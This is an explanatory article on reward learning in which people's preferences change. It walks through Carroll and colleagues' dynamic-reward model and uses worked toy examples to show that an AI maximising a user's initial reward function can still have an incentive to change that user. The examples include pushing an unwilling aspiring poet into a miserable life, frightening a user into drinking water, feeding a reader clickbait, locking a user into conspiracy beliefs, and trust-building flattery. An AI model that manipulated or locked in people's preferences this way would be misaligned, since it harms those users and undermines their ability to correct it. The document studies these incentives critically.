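# How maximising a person's initial reward function can change that person's preferences

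## Fixed reward functions and people who change

A reward function assigns a number to each step of an AI system's interaction with the world, with higher numbers for better steps. To make a system serve a particular person, designers often try to learn a reward function from what the person says, does or approves of, then train the system to maximise the total reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews several of the field's main training methods and notes that they all assume a reward or utility function can model human preferences well. Designers also usually treat the function as fixed, but people change, and the system itself may be one of the things that changes them.

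Suppose a system learns what a person wants today and from then on works only for that, ignoring whatever the person comes to want later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that such a system can still have a reason to change what the person wants. The argument uses a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that bring reward.

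### Decisions one step at a time

The standard model of such a system is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a household assistant might handle someone's dinner, with each evening as one step. The state is everything about the situation that matters for the next decision, such as what is in the fridge and how much money remains for food. An action is something the assistant can do that evening, such as cook a stew or make toast. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. In this example, the assistant burns half of its stews. The reward function takes the state, the action and the next state, and returns a number, here 6 for a good stew, 0 for a burnt one and 1 for toast.

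A policy is a rule that specifies what the system does in each situation. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. Each stew is worth 3 on average, so if H is seven evenings, always cooking stew has an expected total of 7 × 3 = 21, compared with 7 for always making toast. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total, so this assistant always cooks stew, even though it burns a fair number of the stews.

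"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the modeller decides what the state includes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the state might be the positions of the dirt and the furniture for a robot vacuum cleaner, or the entire universe for a system that acts in the wider world. The universe includes the person who eats the dinner, so an ordinary MDP can describe an assistant that changes its user. But an MDP has one reward function, which nothing the system does can alter, so it has no way to express that the user now judges the dinners differently.

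### Putting the person into the model

There is little doubt that people's judgements change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects a good deal of evidence for this from psychology and economics. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, and older adults to emotionally important relationships. Hunger changes how people evaluate risk and delay. People who have just chosen between two options often come to value the chosen one more, mostly when their preference was weak to begin with. The paper also cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which a change to the stream of posts shifted the emotions that users expressed. The emotions people express are not the same as what they want out of life, so the experiment is better evidence that software influences people than that it changes their values.

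Carroll and colleagues build such changes into the model. Their dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩ with these parts:

- S, the set of states of the world outside the person;
- Θ, the set of cognitive states the person can be in, each written θ;
- A, the set of actions open to the system;
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), a transition function that gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together;
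- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

The transitions are joint, so a single action can change both the world and the person, and the person's condition can affect what happens in the world next. For example, an assistant that serves toast and spends the evening praising it may use up the bread and also make the person like toast more.

Each reward function R_θ can score every step, including steps at which the person is in a condition other than θ. People can likewise judge futures in which they have changed. For example, someone may well have a firm view today that it would be awful if an assistant changed their mind, even if they ended up perfectly content. The model includes both this view and the later, contented one, but does not determine which counts.

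Carroll and colleagues call θ the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything in the person that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They define the person's reward function under θ as what a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would produce if someone ran it on the person in that state to find out how they would currently evaluate any possible step. They do not claim that this function captures the person's real good, and it inherits the method's mistakes. For example, a method may infer a preference for clickbait from a user's clicks, or an intention to lose from a weak chess player's moves.

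It also counts some things as changes that most people would not. A person who has just finished breakfast does not want another one, and a method that does not separate appetite from preference will return a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues say that appetite and changes of belief should generally not count as changes of reward function, but they leave the boundary to the best available method, because they doubt that anyone will ever have access to a person's one "true" reward function, if there is such a thing. So "a change in preferences" is often shorthand for a change in θ, which sometimes includes changes that most people would not call changes in preferences. Their argument needs only the premise that the same method, applied to the same person at two times far enough apart, will give different results. They suggest 80 years, to put the difference beyond argument.

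Counting θ as part of the state gives an ordinary MDP with a single reward function that depends on θ, but someone still has to choose that function. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided how to score a whole history of states, actions and cognitive states, there is always an ordinary MDP with the same best policies, provided its states record the history. If what a person wants for Thursday's dinner changes between Monday and Thursday, the reward function must still assign a value to that dinner, and redefining the state doesn't determine what that value should be.

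The model also assumes that the designer knows every reward function the person could come to have and the probabilities of moving between them. No designer knows this, but the assumption seems fair in an argument about what goes wrong, since better measurement cannot fix a failure that occurs under perfect knowledge.

### Two ways to add up the reward

Write θ₀ for the person's cognitive state at the start and θₜ for the one at step t. Two objectives matter most here. The initial reward objective is to maximise the expected value of

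Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

The reward function the person had at the start scores every step, whatever has happened to the person since. The real-time reward objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

Here the person's current reward function scores each step. The two formulas differ by one subscript.

The dinner example shows the difference. Suppose that one evening of toast, with enough praise, leads the person to rate toast at 8 and even a good stew at 2. Under the real-time objective, a week of toast is worth 1 on the first evening and 8 on each of the other six, for a total of 49, compared with 21 for stew. Under the initial objective, the same week of toast is worth only 7, because the person's original preferences still determine the score, so the assistant keeps cooking. These numbers are made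 up, but a forum post, *On Preference Manipulation in Reward Learning Processes*, raises the same worry. It describes a cooking AI that finds it can easily persuade its user to order toast and so "will never have to cook cake again". The post adds that some changes are welcome. For example, a person might distrust an exotic recipe, try the dish and end up loving it.

### Compared with what?

People change even without a system acting on them, so a claim that a system changed someone needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, under which the system takes a "do nothing" action at every step. That policy produces a probability distribution over the courses the person's cognitive state could take, and they define a system as influencing the person if its policy produces a different distribution. They say an objective creates an incentive to influence when every policy that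 is best under it influences the person.

The inaction baseline is clear enough for an assistant that can stay silent, but not for a news feed, which has to show something. In one example, about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. They keep the baseline as a theoretical tool and suggest that designers be especially cautious when nobody can say what inaction would be.

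### Why ignoring later preferences looks safe

The case for the initial reward objective begins with the bad results that maximising real-time reward can produce. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can either expose him to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores each exposure at −100 and each step of inaction at 10. As a believer, he scores exposure at 100 and inaction at −100. Over two steps, constant exposure yields −100 + 100 = 0 in real-time reward and inaction yields 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, exposure yields 100 and inaction 30. The gap widens with each further step, so the system maximises real-time reward by converting Bob at the first opportunity and keeping him converted.

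One could reply that Bob really is happier once he believes, and that a system built to serve him should take that seriously. A second example weakens this reply. Suppose a person can be in either of two conditions. In the first, they score inaction at 5 and the influencing action at 0. In the second, they score inaction at 25 and the influencing action at 20. The influencing action puts them in the second condition for the next step, and inaction puts them in the first. In both conditions, the person would rather the system did nothing. Yet over two steps, starting in the first condition, inaction throughout earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influence followed by inaction earns 0 + 25 = 25. The real-time objective therefore favours an action the person opposes in both conditions, only because scores are higher in the second.

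Under Bob's initial reward function, each exposure subtracts 100 from the total, however much he has come to like it, and each step of inaction adds 10. The best policy is therefore to do nothing. The system gains nothing by changing Bob's preferences, because his new preferences don't count towards the total.

A more general argument for this draws on work by Everitt and colleagues. They say a system has an instrumental goal (a goal it has only as a means to reward) to bring something about if it can cause that thing and the thing raises its reward. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, influencing a quantity can be such a goal only if the quantity lies on a path from one of the system's decisions to a reward. Under the real-time objective, the person's later cognitive state lies on such a path because the action changes θₜ, and θₜ sets the reward. Under the initial objective,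 θ₀ is fixed before the first action and the later cognitive states appear in no reward term, so there appears to be no such path through them.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar idea as a safeguard for the machine's own reward function, the program that computes its reward. A system that judges every future by its current reward function gains nothing by tampering with the program, because it won't use the altered version to judge the result. The intuition about people applies the same reasoning to a human mind. The initial objective is also attractive because it adds up numbers from only one reward function, so it avoids the questionable comparison between the scores of two different selves that caused the problem in the second example above.

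Carroll and colleagues argue in section 3.2 of their paper that a system can have an incentive to change a person's preferences even when it maximises that person's initial reward function, R_θ₀. They are answering an imagined defender who says that if a system optimises for a person's initial wants, "at least there won't be incentives to influence their future wants". The outcomes with the highest reward under R_θ₀ may tend to come with a different cognitive state, or may require one. A system that maximises R_θ₀ will then change the person in the course of reaching those outcomes. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, his assistant encourages him to become one, and he then dislikes the life.

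## A worked case: the man who becomes a poet and dislikes it

Carroll and colleagues call this example the Writer's Curse and name the man Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if the life wouldn't make him happy. On his own, he never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then dislike the life.

### Parfit's version

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, took the original example from his own life. Between the ages of 7 and 24, what he most wanted was to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. In his terms, the desire was not "conditional on its own persistence". Many desires are conditional in this way. For example, someone who wants to go swimming on Saturday usually wants to only if they will still feel like it then. Parfit's other example of a desire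 that is not conditional involves a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will fade.

Parfit's wish to be a poet also faded, though he had not decided that poetry was less worthwhile than he had thought. He then asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to try to write poems now. He is challenging people who think that a rational person should try to fulfil all the desires of their whole life, whenever they have them. They seem to have to say that Parfit has a strong reason to write poems, although he no longer has the slightest desire to, and he thinks most people would find this hard to believe. If they let him ignore the old desire because it is past, they admit that it matters when someone has a desire, and they will find it harder to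 explain why he should care about desires he will only have in the future.

Carroll and colleagues add an assistant to Parfit's story and have the man become a poet and dislike it. They also change what ends the desire, since Parfit lost his without ever fulfilling it, but Derek keeps his until he becomes a poet. Whether Derek changes therefore depends on what the assistant does. An assistant that did nothing while Parfit lost interest in poetry would not have influenced him, because he would have lost interest anyway.

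The adaptation does keep the unconditional desire. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a reward function does not take the person's cognitive state at the step being scored as an input. Ambitious Derek's reward function therefore gives a year as a poet the same score whether he loves that year or hates it. If he instead wanted to be a poet only for as long as he kept wanting it, his initial reward function would give the life no value, because in this example living as a poet always makes him dislike it. The assistant would then gain nothing by encouraging him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions let people express a view about being influenced, but only indirectly, and suggest that a richer model could let people score changes in their own reward function.

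### The model and its numbers

The world outside Derek has two states, depending on whether he is living as a poet. Derek himself has two cognitive states, ambitious and unhappy. The assistant can either encourage him or do nothing. At the start, Derek is ambitious and is not living as a poet.

Encouragement makes Derek a poet, which makes him unhappy, and further encouragement keeps him in that life. If the assistant does nothing, he gives up poetry and his ambition comes back. When the whole interaction is scored by the reward function Derek has at the end, Carroll and colleagues list as a best policy encouraging him at every step except the last and then doing nothing. Stopping at the end helps only if it brings back the ambitious Derek, who rates the years of poetry favourably. This psychology is slightly odd, but some people do idealise a life whenever they aren't living it.

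Carroll and colleagues have unhappy Derek score each step as a poet at −10. In the calculations below, ambitious Derek scores each such step at +10, and all other scores are 0. The +10 and the zeros are made up, but they give the same best policies that Carroll and colleagues report for the initial and real-time objectives.

| Who scores the step | Derek is not a poet | Derek is a poet |
|---|---|---|
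| Ambitious Derek | 0 | +10 |
| Unhappy Derek | 0 | −10 |

### Ten steps with Derek

The horizon is ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, each representing a year. At step 0 Derek is not yet a poet, so that step scores 0 whatever the assistant does. If the assistant encourages him at every step, he is a poet from step 1 to step 9. The initial reward objective uses ambitious Derek's reward function to score those steps, for a total of 0 + 9 × 10 = 90. The real-time objective uses unhappy Derek's reward function, for a total of 0 + 9 × (−10) = −90. If the assistant does nothing, Derek stays ambitious and does not become a poet, so the total is 0 under both objectives.

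The assistant can also stop partway. If it encourages Derek at steps 0, 1 and 2 and then does nothing, he is a poet at steps 1, 2 and 3.

| Plan | Steps as a poet | Total under the initial objective | Total under the real-time objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage three times, then stop | 3 | 30 | −30 |
| Always encourage | 9 | 90 | −90 |

Each further step as a poet adds 10 to the total under the initial objective and subtracts 10 from the total under the real-time objective. The best plan under the initial objective is therefore the worst under the real-time one.

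This is an influence incentive as defined earlier, because every best policy changes the course of Derek's preferences relative to inaction. To reach 90, the assistant has to make Derek a poet by step 1 and keep him one through step 9, so he is unhappy at all nine steps. If the assistant did nothing, Derek would be ambitious at all of them. The encouragement at step 9 is optional because its effect comes too late to count, but by then the assistant has already changed him. The change also moves Derek away from θ₀, the ambitious state in which he began.

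In the earlier example, maximising the same objective meant not exposing Bob to conspiracy theories, because his initial reward function gave every exposure −100. Derek's initial reward function gives its highest score to a life that he always dislikes by the time he lives it. The objective leaves out later preferences in both cases, which protects Bob but not Derek.

It is also strange that no version of Derek enjoys the 90 points. Ambitious Derek's reward function assigns each +10 to a step when Derek is no longer ambitious. The total measures how much Derek, as he was at the start, would have valued the life he later lives unhappily.

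### Changing the details

Some features of the example matter less than they seem to. For instance, the encouragement always succeeds, but suppose it worked only half the time and Derek spent the next step out of poetry whenever it failed. Always encouraging him would then have an expected total of 45 under the initial objective, which is still better than 0. Or suppose ambitious Derek disliked the nagging and subtracted 2 points for each encouragement. The assistant would skip the useless one at step 9, and the other nine would reduce the total by 18 points, to 72.

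A real assistant could surely suggest something less drastic than a whole life of poetry, such as writing at weekends. Suppose this leaves Derek ambitious and he scores it at 6 per step. Nine steps are then worth 54 under both objectives. The initial objective still favours full-time poetry, which it scores at 90, so adding a harmless option doesn't help if ambitious Derek prefers the harmful one.

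The problem remains even if Derek's ambition would have faded by itself, as Parfit's did. Suppose that, without encouragement, Derek becomes indifferent to poetry after step 4 and scores everything at 0 from then on. Under the initial objective, doing nothing is still worth 0 and always encouraging him is still worth 90. Even an assistant that could not act until step 5, when Derek no longer wished to write, would push him into poetry, provided its encouragement still worked. It would be acting as if his old desire gave him a strong reason to write poems now, a conclusion that Parfit expected most people to find hard to believe. The theory Parfit was criticising counted present desires as well as past ones, whereas the initial objective gives Derek's present desires no weight.

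### How bad it can get

The −10 can also change. Let unhappy Derek score each step as a poet at −M, where M is any positive number. Under the initial objective, always encouraging him is still worth 90 and doing nothing is still worth 0, because unhappy Derek's scores are not part of either sum. The assistant therefore chooses the same plan for every value of M. The real-time total of that plan is

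0 + 9 × (−M) = −9M.

The total is −90 if M is 10 and −9,000 if M is 1,000. It has no lower bound, since M can be arbitrarily large. With a horizon of H steps, the total is −(H − 1)M, so a longer interaction also makes it worse.

This is what Carroll and colleagues mean when they say that optimising the initial reward can be arbitrarily bad as measured by real-time reward. Their claim covers a family of examples, one for each M, and the loss in any single example with a finite horizon is finite.

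Derek would end up at the bottom of the scale even if a designer required all scores to lie between −10 and 10. One might propose such a limit on the grounds that the scores have no natural unit, so a very large M doesn't mean very much. Derek's real-time total could then never fall below −90, but he would still give −10, the lowest score allowed, at every step after the first.

A second objection is that real-time totals add up scores from different selves, as if ambitious Derek's points and unhappy Derek's points were worth the same. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense, and whether a person's good is a sum over time. This case doesn't require comparing the two selves. If unhappy Derek scores all ten steps on his own scale, always encouraging him comes to −9M and doing nothing comes to 0, so he would judge the assistant's plan arbitrarily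 bad without anyone converting his points into ambitious Derek's. The calculation still adds up scores over time, but so does the initial objective. Carroll and colleagues think the result matters even to people who doubt that real-time reward is a good measure, because it seems wrong for a system to lead someone into constant unhappiness for the sake of a goal they no longer have.

The assistant would behave the same way if Derek came to enjoy being a poet. Suppose he scored each step as a poet at +20. Always encouraging him would still be worth 90 under the initial objective, and the real-time total would now be 180. Many people would be grateful to an assistant that had done this for them. But the initial objective gives the same value whether Derek ends up grateful or miserable, so the assistant has no reason to find out in advance which will happen.

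The argument about M also works in reverse. If unhappy Derek's score goes back to −10 and ambitious Derek scores each step as a poet at +G, an assistant that maximises real-time reward still does nothing, however large G is, because Derek is never ambitious and a poet at the same time. By ambitious Derek's standards, doing nothing forgoes 9G. So each objective can do arbitrarily badly by the standard of the other, and the arithmetic alone does not determine whose evaluation should have authority. Carroll and colleagues call the policy of always encouraging Derek undesirable, but they say that this is a normative judgement and that readers may disagree.

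### What one example can prove

The claim being tested was that a system that maximises a person's initial reward has no incentive to change what the person wants. This was supposed to follow from the form of the objective, whoever the person was, so a single counterexample refutes it, even if the person in it is invented. Carroll and colleagues accordingly describe their simple examples as "proofs of existence" of failure cases. Whether ambitious Derek's +10 faithfully measures what he wants is a separate question.

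A second example has the same result, so the problem isn't limited to artistic ambition. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can do nothing, or it can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three or four. Charlie's initial reward function assigns −1 to drinking one unit and 0 to drinking two. He will drink two only if he aims for three, so making him aim for three is the best plan under that function. But once he aims for three, his new reward function assigns −5 to drinking two, because he is both missing his target and worrying about it.

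With the same timing as in Derek's case, ten steps of this plan are worth −1 under the initial objective, compared with −10 for doing nothing. In real time they are worth −1 + 9 × (−5) = −46, compared with the same −10. Charlie gets the amount of water he originally wanted but is more dissatisfied than before. The means are also more troubling than in Derek's case, because friends often encourage each other's ambitions, but few people would want an assistant that frightened them into drinking more water.

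Neither example shows how often this happens. Carroll and colleagues built both by hand, and they call Charlie's case somewhat implausible. They say they chose reward values that a person in each cognitive state could plausibly give, which makes the examples more credible but doesn't make them typical. They leave more realistic settings, with data from real people, to future work.

Derek's case requires someone who would not have pursued the ambition alone, and an assistant persuasive enough to change that. Some people work for years to become lawyers or doctors and then regret it, but most of them did so without an AI system pushing them, and a system that merely watched would not have influenced them. A catastrophic outcome also requires a large M. The argument for unbounded loss allows M to take any value, so it gives no reason to think that people who get what they once wanted usually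 end up very unhappy.

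## When the best plan under the initial reward changes the person

Derek's assistant and Charlie's assistant both change the person they work for, and both would earn less initial reward if they didn't. For any person and system, one can ask how much initial reward the system would lose if it had to leave the person's preferences alone, though the answer depends on what counts as leaving them alone.

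### Influence and its direction

The baseline is again the inaction policy, π_noop. The course of a person's cognitive state over H steps is ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_(H−1)). Carroll and colleagues call the distribution of these courses under inaction, P(ξ^θ | π_noop), the natural reward evolution. For example, under inaction, a teenager who loves horror films might have a 70% chance of still loving them in three years and a 30% chance of preferring something else.

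In this notation, a policy π influences the person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

If a film recommender raised the teenager's chance of staying with horror from 70% to 71%, that would count as influence, however small the change and whether or not the teenager would welcome it. The definition also compares the whole course of the teenager's preferences over time, so a recommender that put them off horror for a year and then revived their interest would have influenced them, even if they ended up with the preferences they would have had anyway.

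There is an incentive for influence only if every best policy changes how the person's preferences would naturally evolve. If even one best policy doesn't, there is no incentive, but the system may still choose one that does. Suppose ambitious Derek scored a year of poetry at 0. Encouraging him and doing nothing would then tie, and nothing in the objective would stop the assistant from encouraging him.

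Carroll and colleagues also give what they call a rough working definition of the direction of influence. There is an incentive for influence towards a particular θ if θ is the person's most likely cognitive state at time T under every best policy but not under inaction. They don't fix T, and the choice can change the result. Every best plan for Derek's ten steps leaves him unhappy at step 9, whereas inaction would have kept him ambitious, so there is an incentive towards unhappiness if T is 9. If T is 10, there is no such incentive, because the encouragement at step 9 is optional and without it Derek is ambitious again at step 10. It seems best to set T to the last step that counts towards the total reward.

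### The gap between two totals

The definition of an incentive refers to every best policy, but two numbers are enough to check whether an incentive exists when there are finitely many states, cognitive states, actions and steps. The test below is not in Carroll and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their definitions.

Let V be the highest expected total of initial reward that any policy can reach:

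V = max E[Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], over all policies π.

Let V_nat be the highest expected total among the policies that leave the natural evolution intact, meaning those with P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop). There is always at least one such policy, namely inaction. V can't be lower than V_nat, because V is the maximum over a larger set. The initial reward objective creates an incentive for influence exactly when

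V > V_nat.

To see why, suppose first that V is greater than V_nat. Then no policy that leaves the natural evolution intact can reach V, so every best policy influences the person, and there is an incentive by definition. If the two are equal, some policy that leaves the natural evolution intact reaches V_nat and is therefore among the best, so there is no incentive. The second case assumes that the problem is finite. In an infinite problem, policies that leave the natural evolution intact might come ever closer to V without reaching it, so there could be an incentive even when V equals V_nat.

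The gap V − V_nat is the initial reward that the system would give up if it had to leave the person alone. In Derek's case it is 90 − 0 = 90. The definition treats a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 90 alike, but training rarely finds the exact best policy, so a gap of 0.01 might never affect what a real system does.

Some gap is also almost inevitable, because nearly any useful assistant changes the probabilities of a person's future preferences, beliefs and moods. For example, suppose someone's initial reward function gives points for speaking Spanish. A tutor can only earn points by changing the person, and teaching them Spanish will change what they believe about verbs and perhaps which films they like. The tutor therefore has an incentive to influence its pupil, and there is nothing wrong with that. So an objective isn't bad merely because it creates an incentive for influence.

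Kanwal and Tran propose a looser standard, which they call bounded influence. A system may shift a person's preferences by at most δ_max in one step and by at most a budget B over the whole horizon. When nobody can observe the preferences directly, they suggest comparing the choices the person would make in some fixed situation. The test can use this standard if V_nat is replaced by the best total within the budget. The gap is then what the system would gain by exceeding the budget. However, the limits apply only to the distance and speed of the shift, so a budget large enough for the Spanish lessons might also be large enough to make someone miserable.

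### What it costs to change someone

Changing a person can take a while, and the person may dislike the process. Suppose it takes k steps. Under the initial reward function, each of these steps scores c less than leaving the person alone would, and each later step scores g more. Over H steps the system loses kc and gains (H − k)g, so changing the person pays when

(H − k)g > kc.

This section applies the gap test to a choice between two plans, which is also derived here rather than taken from Carroll and colleagues. In a made-up example, Ines would like a tidy flat, but the mess doesn't bother her enough to tidy it. Her assistant could nag her for four weeks, which would turn her into someone who can't sit down in an untidy room, and from then on she would keep the flat tidy herself. Her initial reward function gives −3 to a week of nagging, +2 to a week in a tidy flat and 0 to an ordinary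 week, so k is 4, c is 3 and g is 2.

| Horizon | Four weeks of nagging | Tidy weeks afterwards | Total | Total for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −12 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 10 weeks | −12 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 weeks | −12 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 2 | 0 |
| 52 weeks | −12 | 48 × 2 = 96 | 84 | 0 |

The assistant has an incentive to change Ines only if it adds up reward over eleven weeks or more. Rearranging the inequality gives H > k(1 + c/g), and here the right-hand side is 4 × 2.5 = 10. If g is positive, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile, however unpleasant the process is.

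Both c and g come from the initial reward function, so neither number would change even if the new Ines were miserable every time a guest left a cup on the table.

### Why a change can raise the total

Derek changes because he reaches the state that his initial reward function scores highest, and living as a poet makes him unhappy. The assistant gains nothing from the unhappiness itself. If Derek could live the same life and stay ambitious, the total would still be 90, and there would be no gap. The gap exists because every available plan that gives him this life also changes him.

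Charlie always falls one unit short of his target, so a plan can get him the two units he first wanted only by raising his target to three. Over ten steps, the best plan that leaves his target alone is worth −10 under his initial reward and the best plan overall is worth −1, a gap of 9.

Charlie's case also shows a flaw in the argument, based on the work of Everitt and colleagues, that under the initial objective no path leads through the person's later cognitive state to a reward. Charlie's target affects how much he drinks, which is part of the state of the world that his initial reward function scores. The initial objective leaves out what Charlie later thinks of the result, but the result still depends on what he later does. The same is true of any goal that depends partly on people's own efforts.

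A better way of getting Charlie to drink would remove the incentive to change his target. Suppose the assistant could put a full jug on his desk, and this made him drink two units while he still aimed for two. Leaving his target alone would then be worth −1, the same as changing it. If he minded being frightened even slightly, the jug would be the better plan.

Updating the assistant's reward function once Charlie has changed would not necessarily help either. Charlie would then aim for three units and drink two, and the best plan under his new reward function would be to raise his target to four. Carroll and colleagues also find this when they score everything by the reward function of a Charlie who aims for three. Their model has no target above four, but if it did, the process could continue.

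A single action can also both earn initial reward and change the person. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a reader initially scores clickbait a little higher than ordinary news. Clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, and after that the reader gets less out of the feed. The scores below are made up to fit the example.

| Who scores the step | News | Clickbait |
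|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 2 | 3 |
| Disillusioned reader | 0 | −1 |

Suppose news restores the reader's trust by the next step and showing news counts as inaction. Over ten steps, showing clickbait every time is worth 10 × 3 = 30 under the initial objective. The best plan that keeps the reader trusting for all ten steps shows news nine times and then clickbait once, so the reader loses trust only after the last step. This plan is worth 9 × 2 + 3 = 21, so the gap is again 9. Showing clickbait every time gives a real-time total of 3 + 9 × (−1) = −6.

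The disillusionment does not increase the feed's total. If the feed had honest stories that the trusting reader enjoyed just as much, it could show those instead and get the same total. Under the definition above, there is still an incentive to disillusion the reader, because every best plan does so, though some people would call the disillusionment a side effect and not the product of an incentive.

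### Longer and shorter horizons

Some researchers recommend short horizons to protect against influence, and others recommend long ones. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by pointing out that a longer horizon can make influence more or less likely. It gives the system time for plans that take many steps, and it gives the benefits of a change more time to outweigh the costs, as happened with Ines. But if the harm from influence arrives late, a longer horizon can include that harm in the total reward and so remove the incentive to influence the person.

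Clickbait is their example of late harm. A feed that maximises the reader's real-time reward only one step ahead always shows clickbait to a trusting reader, because clickbait gives a reward of 3 and news gives 2. Over ten steps, the same objective favours news until the last step, because clickbait disillusions the reader, who gives low scores from then on. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

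Planning over a longer horizon doesn't help this reader under the initial objective, which scores every step with the trusting reader's reward function. Clickbait is therefore always worth 3 and news 2, and the reader's later disappointment is never counted. Carroll and colleagues list showing clickbait at every step as the best policy under this objective.

Suppose instead that one clickbait story were enough to make the disappointed reader cancel the feed, and that the trusting reader's function gave 0 to any step without the feed. Showing clickbait at the start would then be worth only 3 in total. The best plan would be nine steps of news followed by one clickbait story, worth 21, and the system would no longer have an incentive to disillusion the reader. So under the initial objective, a person's later unhappiness can restrain the system only if it makes them act in a way that lowers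 the score their earlier self would have given. Derek doesn't quit poetry as long as the assistant keeps encouraging him, so his unhappiness never lowers the total.

The benefits of a change may also fade, in which case the simple inequality no longer applies. In one example that Carroll and colleagues score in real time, influence gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another of their examples, the better plan changes with every added step. One path changes the person and gives 1 per step. The other leaves the person alone and gives a small reward ε, less than 1, followed by 2 and 0 in turn. Over three steps, changing the person totals 3 and leaving them alone totals 2 + ε. Over four steps, the totals are 4 and 4 + ε. These rewards all come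 from the initial reward function, so the example applies to the initial objective too. Carroll and colleagues consider such alternation very unlikely in practice, but it rules out a general rule that shorter or longer horizons are safer.

A designer might instead let the system run indefinitely and plan a fixed number of steps ahead, treating the person's current preferences as the initial ones each time it plans. This would be better for Derek, but the resulting cycle would be rather absurd. The assistant would encourage him while he was ambitious and stop once he was unhappy. He would then give up poetry and become ambitious again, and the assistant would resume its encouragement. Over ten years he would spend every second year as a poet, so he would be unhappy for five years instead of nine.

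### Reward lock-in

Maximising the initial reward function can also keep a person's preferences the same when they would otherwise have changed. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his reward function. That function assigns 1,000 to ten steps of exposure and −1,000 to ten steps of inaction, so the system keeps exposing him. Without exposure, he would have returned to his natural state after one step, so the system influences Bob even though his preferences never change.

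Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that if Bob returned to his natural state by chance, the system would still expose him, against his new wishes, because only his initial reward function counts. Relearning his reward function at regular intervals might not help either, because as long as the system has kept him a believer, he will say that he wants more of the same.

The system will therefore steer Bob away from conspiracy videos if it learns his preferences before he first watches one, but will keep showing them to him if it learns his preferences a week later. The same could happen with a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user who at first endorses unhealthy ways of thinking but would have come to question them. A chatbot that maximises his initial reward would probably encourage those ways of thinking.

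Bob's exposures earn 100 each whether or not he stays a believer, so his lock-in is a by-product, much like the reader's disillusionment. A second example has a robot that keeps a person's preferences fixed because it earns more that way. The setting is Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve soup together. One player is a human, the other a robot, and a finished dish is worth 25 points. Carroll and colleagues suppose that the human also has a favourite job, and write the human's reward function as

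R_θ = change in score + θ × (onion delivered) + (1 − θ) × (plate delivered),

where each bracket is 1 if the human has just done that job and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0 the human enjoys only delivering plates, and at θ = 1 only delivering onions. Each dish needs three onions and one plate.

Doing a job makes the human like it more. Delivering an onion moves θ to ½(1 + θ), and delivering a plate moves it to ½θ. A human who starts at θ = 0 reaches ½ after one onion and ¾ after two. At θ = ½, delivering the three onions for a dish gives the human 1.5 points of enjoyment, while delivering the plate gives only 0.5, so a single onion is enough to make the onion job more attractive.

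Now suppose the human starts at 0 and wanders over to the far side of the kitchen. Nothing there interests them, but on the way back they could pick up an onion and put it in a pot, which would help the score and take almost no effort. They would then want to keep delivering onions and leave the plates to the robot. Their initial reward function gives 1 point for each plate they deliver and nothing for each onion, so the robot has an incentive to stand in the way and keep them from delivering the first onion and finding out that they like it.

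If blocking the human meant one fewer finished dish, the robot would do it only if it led to more than 25 extra plate deliveries. Carroll and colleagues reason through the game without training a robot on it, so the example shows what the objective rewards, not what a trained robot would learn. The harm still seems realistic, because people often discover what they like by trying things they had no particular wish to do. If the robot maximised real-time reward instead, it would have a reason to block the plates. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a human who had come to prefer onions would get more enjoyment per dish and score higher.

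Carroll and colleagues adapted the term "lock-in" from "value lock-in", which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill discuss as a danger to whole societies. Reward lock-in concerns one person over the course of one interaction with a system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) attributes part of the lock-in in its model to a "trust trap". An assistant that closely fits a user's past preferences earns their trust, so they use it more. The extra use gives it more influence, which holds them to the preferences it learnt earlier. Flattery makes the trap harder to notice, because a user who sees no mismatch has no reason to correct the assistant.

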